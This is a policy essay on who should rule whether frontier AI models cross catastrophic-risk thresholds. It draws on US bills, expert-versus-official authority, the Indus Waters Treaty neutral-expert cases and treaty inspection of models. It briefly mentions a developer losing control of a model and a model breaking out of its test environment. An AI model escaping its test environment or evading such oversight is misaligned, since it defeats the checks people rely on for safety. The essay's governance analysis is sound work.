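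The bill would license private verification organisations. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that they would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed. This differs from judging whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, which a developer could get wrong even with an excellent framework.

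PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* would give an official, the Secretary of Commerce, the power to suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that some events, such as a developer losing control of a model, would count as critical safety incidents even if they caused no harm. Such incidents are easier to establish than a capability, so they could be good triggers for convening an expert panel.

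Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification, points out that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved poor. Verifiers would compete, which could improve their methods but would also reward leniency if developers chose among them. It would be safer for the government to assign verifiers to developers. The bill would have Congress's audit office report each year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

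Other proposals rely more on officials. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to run compulsory tests on the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Illinois legislators, meanwhile, passed a bill that requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

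Neither California's two audit laws nor the federal bills give independent experts the final decision on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The California laws are already law, but the FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Any federal bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

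### Who should have the last word?

Accountable officials have a good claim to the binding decision. Holding back a model can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars and deprive patients or security teams of a useful tool, while releasing it can put strangers at risk. Voters can remove a government that weighs these harms badly, but they cannot remove independent experts. The court in *Pfizer* similarly said that scientific expertise alone does not entitle anyone to exercise public authority. Officials may also be more cautious than experts, as the EU was about the antibiotic in that case.

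Officials can also have relevant information that a panel lacks, such as secret intelligence that a hostile group is trying to use the model. But such information is usually a reason to add precautions, and officials can do that under their own powers whatever the panel finds.

The argument for letting experts decide is that officials have many other interests to protect. In 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's conclusion that a morning-after pill was safe to sell without a prescription to girls of any age. Voters were strongly divided on the subject, and an election year was about to begin. A federal judge later called her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the agency to allow the sales.

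AI creates similar pressures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes a conflict for the Commission, which would be restricting mostly American companies while trying to persuade an unwilling American government to accept international safety rules. In the United States, a commerce secretary would have to stop a product from an industry whose growth the same department promotes. A panel member with a fixed term and no trade negotiations to run can more easily say that a model is dangerous. Conflict-of-interest rules can't stop a politician from caring about the economy, but they can reduce the pressures on experts, especially those from developers that control their access and future jobs.

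A panel finding that takes effect unless an official overrides it combines expert judgment and accountability better than a binding finding does. The legislature would define the threshold and the standard of proof. A panel would decide whether a model had crossed it, and precautions would start unless a named official objected within 14 days and published scientific reasons. The official could suspend the precautions sooner in an emergency, for example if they stopped a hospital from using the model. The developer or an independent public body could challenge the result in court. This would probably satisfy both *Meroni* and the American cases, since an accountable person would control the outcome.

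A finding that a model is below the threshold should end only the precautions tied to that threshold, and leave officials free to restrict the model for other reasons. If the official does nothing for 14 days, a finding of "crossed" leaves the public protected, but a finding of "not crossed" would release the model without anyone accountable having read the evidence. For the most severe thresholds, the official should therefore have to sign a finding of "not crossed" personally.

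## Can states be bound by an expert's finding?

States can agree by treaty to accept an expert's finding, but no court can force them to comply. India and Pakistan signed such a treaty in 1960. It sends engineering disagreements about their shared rivers to a neutral expert, whose decision is final on the matters the treaty leaves to experts. Both countries accepted the first expert's decision in 2007. India started the second case but stopped taking part in 2025.

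### Questions, differences and disputes

The Indus Waters Treaty gives India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. The western rivers pass through Indian-controlled territory before they reach Pakistan. India may build hydroelectric plants on them, but the treaty limits how much water the plants can store and where their outlets can go. Pakistan fears that without these limits, India could hold back water when crops need it or release a flood.

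Under *The Indus Waters Treaty*, each country has a commissioner, normally a senior engineer. The commissioners exchange river data every month, and either can demand a site visit. A disagreement about what the treaty means, or about a fact that might amount to a breach, starts as a "question", which the two commissioners try to settle. If they fail, it becomes a "difference". Either commissioner can send a difference to a neutral expert if it falls within a list of 23 technical matters, such as whether a new plant's design meets the treaty's criteria. Anything outside the list becomes a "dispute", which the governments try to negotiate. If that fails, either government can ask for a court of arbitration.

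The expert must be a highly qualified engineer. If the two governments cannot agree on one within a month, the World Bank, which brokered the treaty, chooses one after consulting both, unless they have named someone else in advance to choose. The expert decides whether a contested question is on the list, but cannot award compensation unless both sides ask. The losing side normally pays the expert's fees. The decision binds both states and any later court of arbitration, but only on the matter the expert decided.

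### The Baglihar dam

Pakistan asked for an expert in January 2005, after almost five years of talks about India's Baglihar dam on the Chenab. In May the World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer. The Indian Embassy's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* describes five meetings over 18 months and visits to the dam site and to a hydraulic model of the dam. Lafitte gave his decision on 12 February 2007:

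| Feature | India's design | Pakistan's position | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest flood the dam must withstand | 16,500 cubic metres a second | 14,900 | 16,500 |
| Spillway, which releases excess water | With gates | Without gates | With gates |
| Height of the spillway gates | Low, to flush out sediment | Too low | Acceptable |
| Freeboard, the height of the dam above the full water level | 4.5 metres | Too high | 3 metres |
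| Pondage, the water stored to meet peaks in demand | 37.5 million cubic metres | 6.22 million | 32.56 million |
| Intake to the turbines | 818 metres above sea level | Too low | 821 metres |

Each side could claim to have won. Kashmir Life's *Baglihar* counts three decisions for each country, while PTI's *World Bank expert clears Baglihar project* (2007) reported that Lafitte had overruled every objection except the one about the dam's height. According to Business Recorder's *Baglihar dam design violates treaty* (2007), Pakistan's water minister announced that the design violated the treaty and urged India to respect the verdict. India did better on the numbers. Lafitte cut the dam's height by 1.5 metres, from 144.5. The two countries' positions on pondage were 31.28 million cubic metres apart, and he moved 4.94 million, or about 16 per cent of the way, from India's position towards Pakistan's.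 An American diplomatic cable published by Dawn described the overall design as intact.

Both governments accepted the decision, and India opened the plant in 2008. Pakistan then complained that India had reduced the river's flow too much while filling the reservoir, and the commissioners settled that complaint in 2010. Neither country asked another expert to decide whether India had built what Lafitte required. This is encouraging, but India had to give up very little, and a government told to shut down its most capable AI model would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

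Contrary to another prediction in the cable, the ruling did not clear the way for India's other projects. In 2013 a court of arbitration ruling on the Kishenganga plant held that Lafitte's decision applied only to Baglihar, and it restricted the sediment-flushing method he had accepted. If an AI treaty also limited each finding to its own case, states could reopen every argument about test methods whenever a new model appeared. It would be better to make an accepted method binding until the experts give reasons for changing it.

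### Two tribunals for the same dams

The current case concerns Kishenganga, a 330-megawatt plant that opened in 2018, and Ratle, an 850-megawatt plant still under construction. Pakistan objects to much the same features as at Baglihar. It had wanted a neutral expert for Baglihar and at first requested one for these plants too, but in 2016 it asked for a court of arbitration instead, while India asked for a neutral expert. Pakistan probably changed its mind because the expert there, an engineer, had left Baglihar largely intact, whereas the court's 2013 ruling on flushing sediment would help it against future dams.

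The World Bank put both requests on hold for years, then granted both in October 2022. It appointed Michel Lino, a French dam engineer, as the neutral expert and filled places on the court. According to Mondaq's *Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration*, the Bank believed the treaty gave it no power to decide which process came first.

India considers the court illegal. Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) makes a similar argument, that one commissioner can send a difference to an expert but cannot turn it into a dispute without the other commissioner's agreement or the expert's opinion. The treaty partly supports this argument, since it bars steps towards a court while an expert is dealing with the difference. But a difference outside the expert's provisions automatically becomes a dispute, and the treaty does not clearly cover cases where one side asks for a court before any expert has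 started work. The court ruled in July 2023 that it could hear the case. Lino ruled in January 2025, more than two years after his appointment, that he could decide the points India had given him.

The two processes now overlap. In May 2026 the court ruled that India must calculate pondage using a realistic forecast of a plant's capacity and demand, not one designed to inflate the storage allowed (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage*, 2026). The Permanent Court of Arbitration, based in The Hague, provides staff for both cases. Lino still has to decide how much pondage the two plants may have. If his answer departs from the court's method, the losing state can argue that he decided a legal question. The court has already held that an expert's decision outside his competence binds no one, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration reported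 in August 2025.

The same dispute could arise over an AI threshold. A state that expected to fail the tests would argue that the meaning of "meaningful help to a novice" was a legal question, while one that expected to pass would call it technical. The treaty should therefore give the experts 14 days to decide whether a question is within their remit, and bar any parallel case while they work. If the meaning of a term remained in dispute, they could report the result under each reading, as an expert under a contract can. Precautions would stay in place until a court chose a reading.

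### The walkout

On 22 April 2025 militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of supporting them and the next day placed the treaty "in abeyance". *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) quotes the water researcher Naho Mirumachi, who points out that the word does not appear in the treaty. Under its terms, the treaty stays in force until the two countries ratify another treaty to end it.

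India asked Lino to suspend his work. He refused, because suspension would have let one side decide when the case stopped and restarted, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026). India then stopped taking part. Lino went ahead with a five-day meeting in Vienna in November 2025, questioned Pakistan on both countries' written cases, and invited India to comment afterwards. India did not reply.

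So a state cannot end such a case by leaving it, but it can weaken the evidence. Lino had already visited both plants in June 2024. After the walkout, he planned to decide without another site visit or round of written arguments, and India never sent the updated construction schedule he had ordered. In an AI case, a government that left before the experts tested its model could deprive them of nearly all the evidence they needed.

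India also kept building. Pakistan had asked Lino to get India to promise not to pour concrete for part of Ratle's spillway until after his next visit. Lino decided that the treaty let him control his own procedure but not the construction. He could only warn India that it might have to alter finished work.

On 31 August 2026 the court ruled unanimously that the treaty remained in force, and it barred India from concreting Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision. Ahmed and Saaliq (2026), in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*, give the expected date of that decision as July 2027, six months later than Lino had planned in December. India must also report changes to its construction schedule. According to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty*, the court refused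 two of Pakistan's other requests, including one to confirm that India was building at its own risk.

India's foreign ministry rejected the ruling as the work of an "illegally constituted body" and said the treaty remained in abeyance, Arab News reported. No police force or higher court can make India stop construction. But Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) reported in September that India could use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs, which take years to build. This gives Pakistan some time, whereas a state that walked out of an AI agreement could release a restricted model the same day.

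### What makes states comply?

Other governments, lenders and contractors can still learn from an unenforceable finding which side has broken the agreement. International law also allows the injured state to respond with proportionate measures of its own, but Pakistan, as a downstream country, has few such measures available.

Nuclear inspections are a less comfortable precedent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report their findings to a board of 35 states, which decides whether a country has broken its obligations. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and by early July Iran had suspended its cooperation with the agency. The vote did not necessarily cause either event, since the conflict was much older. But states negotiating an AI treaty should expect that other states might use a finding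 to justify force, and that the accused state might respond by shutting inspectors out.

An AI treaty therefore has to specify what other members will do after a finding or a walkout. They could stop selling chips to the state concerned, cut off its access to their data centres or ban its models from their markets. Each government can take these steps itself, without a court. Members could also suspend their own limits, a traditional response to a breach. That should be a last resort, because it would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

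These measures would work best against countries that import their chips. The United States and China, which have the most capable models, would be the hardest to pressure. Each would comply mainly because it wanted the other to keep complying. An expert can help by replacing a rival's accusation with a neutral finding, but cannot create a shared interest in compliance where none exists.

### Inspecting a model

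A half-built dam stays in place, where satellites can photograph it. Large training runs are visible in a similar way. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10^26 operations and a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run at the limit needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A state would struggle to hide that much power use from satellites and electricity records, although it could split the work among several sites.

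The finished model is much easier to hide. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a pocket notebook. Sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it and would fit in an ordinary office. Inspectors can record a digital fingerprint of the model they test and use it later to check whether the file has changed. They cannot use it to tell whether other copies exist or whether someone has trained a copy further. States can therefore verify a limit on training much more reliably than a promise not to use a dangerous model.

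Governments also find it harder than companies to grant access. An expert who tests a model's ability to attack computers may learn of flaws that the host country's spies hope to use. The host will also worry that a foreign inspector might steal the model. As a compromise, the experts could run the tests in the host country, on computers with no outside connection. They would bring sealed test questions and leave with only the scores and their finding. They would still need training records to check that the host had not substituted a weaker model, and those records are among the host's most valuable secrets. Some governments will refuse even on these terms, so if a government has not granted access by a deadline, the treaty should treat its model as having crossed the threshold.

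Finding neutral people would be difficult too. Switzerland and France had no stake in the Chenab, and many countries train dam engineers. But the people best able to test frontier models mostly live in the countries whose models they would judge, or in those countries' close allies. A treaty could fund training for testers elsewhere and bar citizens of the accusing and accused states from voting.

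Speed is another problem. Lafitte took 21 months from his appointment to reach his finding, long enough for METR's measure of task length to double almost six times. The treaty would need a standing panel that already had access and could order a pause, which Lino had no power to do.

### Who would decide under the current proposals?

The international proposals of November 2026 are at a much earlier stage than the treaty of 1960. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no common risk limits. An expert would therefore have no common limit to judge a model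 against.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Countries would still have to negotiate what the overseers could decide. The UN already has a scientific panel of 40 experts, but its job is to summarise research without prescribing policy.

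Finland and Norway have an initiative to create a body that would monitor AI. Monitoring would be valuable even without binding findings, since the Indus commissioners also begin with shared data and site visits. But if a body that only monitors reported that a model was dangerous, each government could still decide whether it agreed. For the body's findings to bind governments, its founding agreement would have to specify which questions it could answer, who appoints its experts and what follows from a finding.

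States could begin by giving a panel a short list of questions, such as whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations or whether a model broke out of its test environment. Like the height of a dam, these are more factual matters than whether a model is too dangerous. Governments could add capability thresholds as the tests improved. Even the short list would require the United States and China to admit inspectors to their data centres, and neither signed even the Paris Call's promise of testing "where appropriate".
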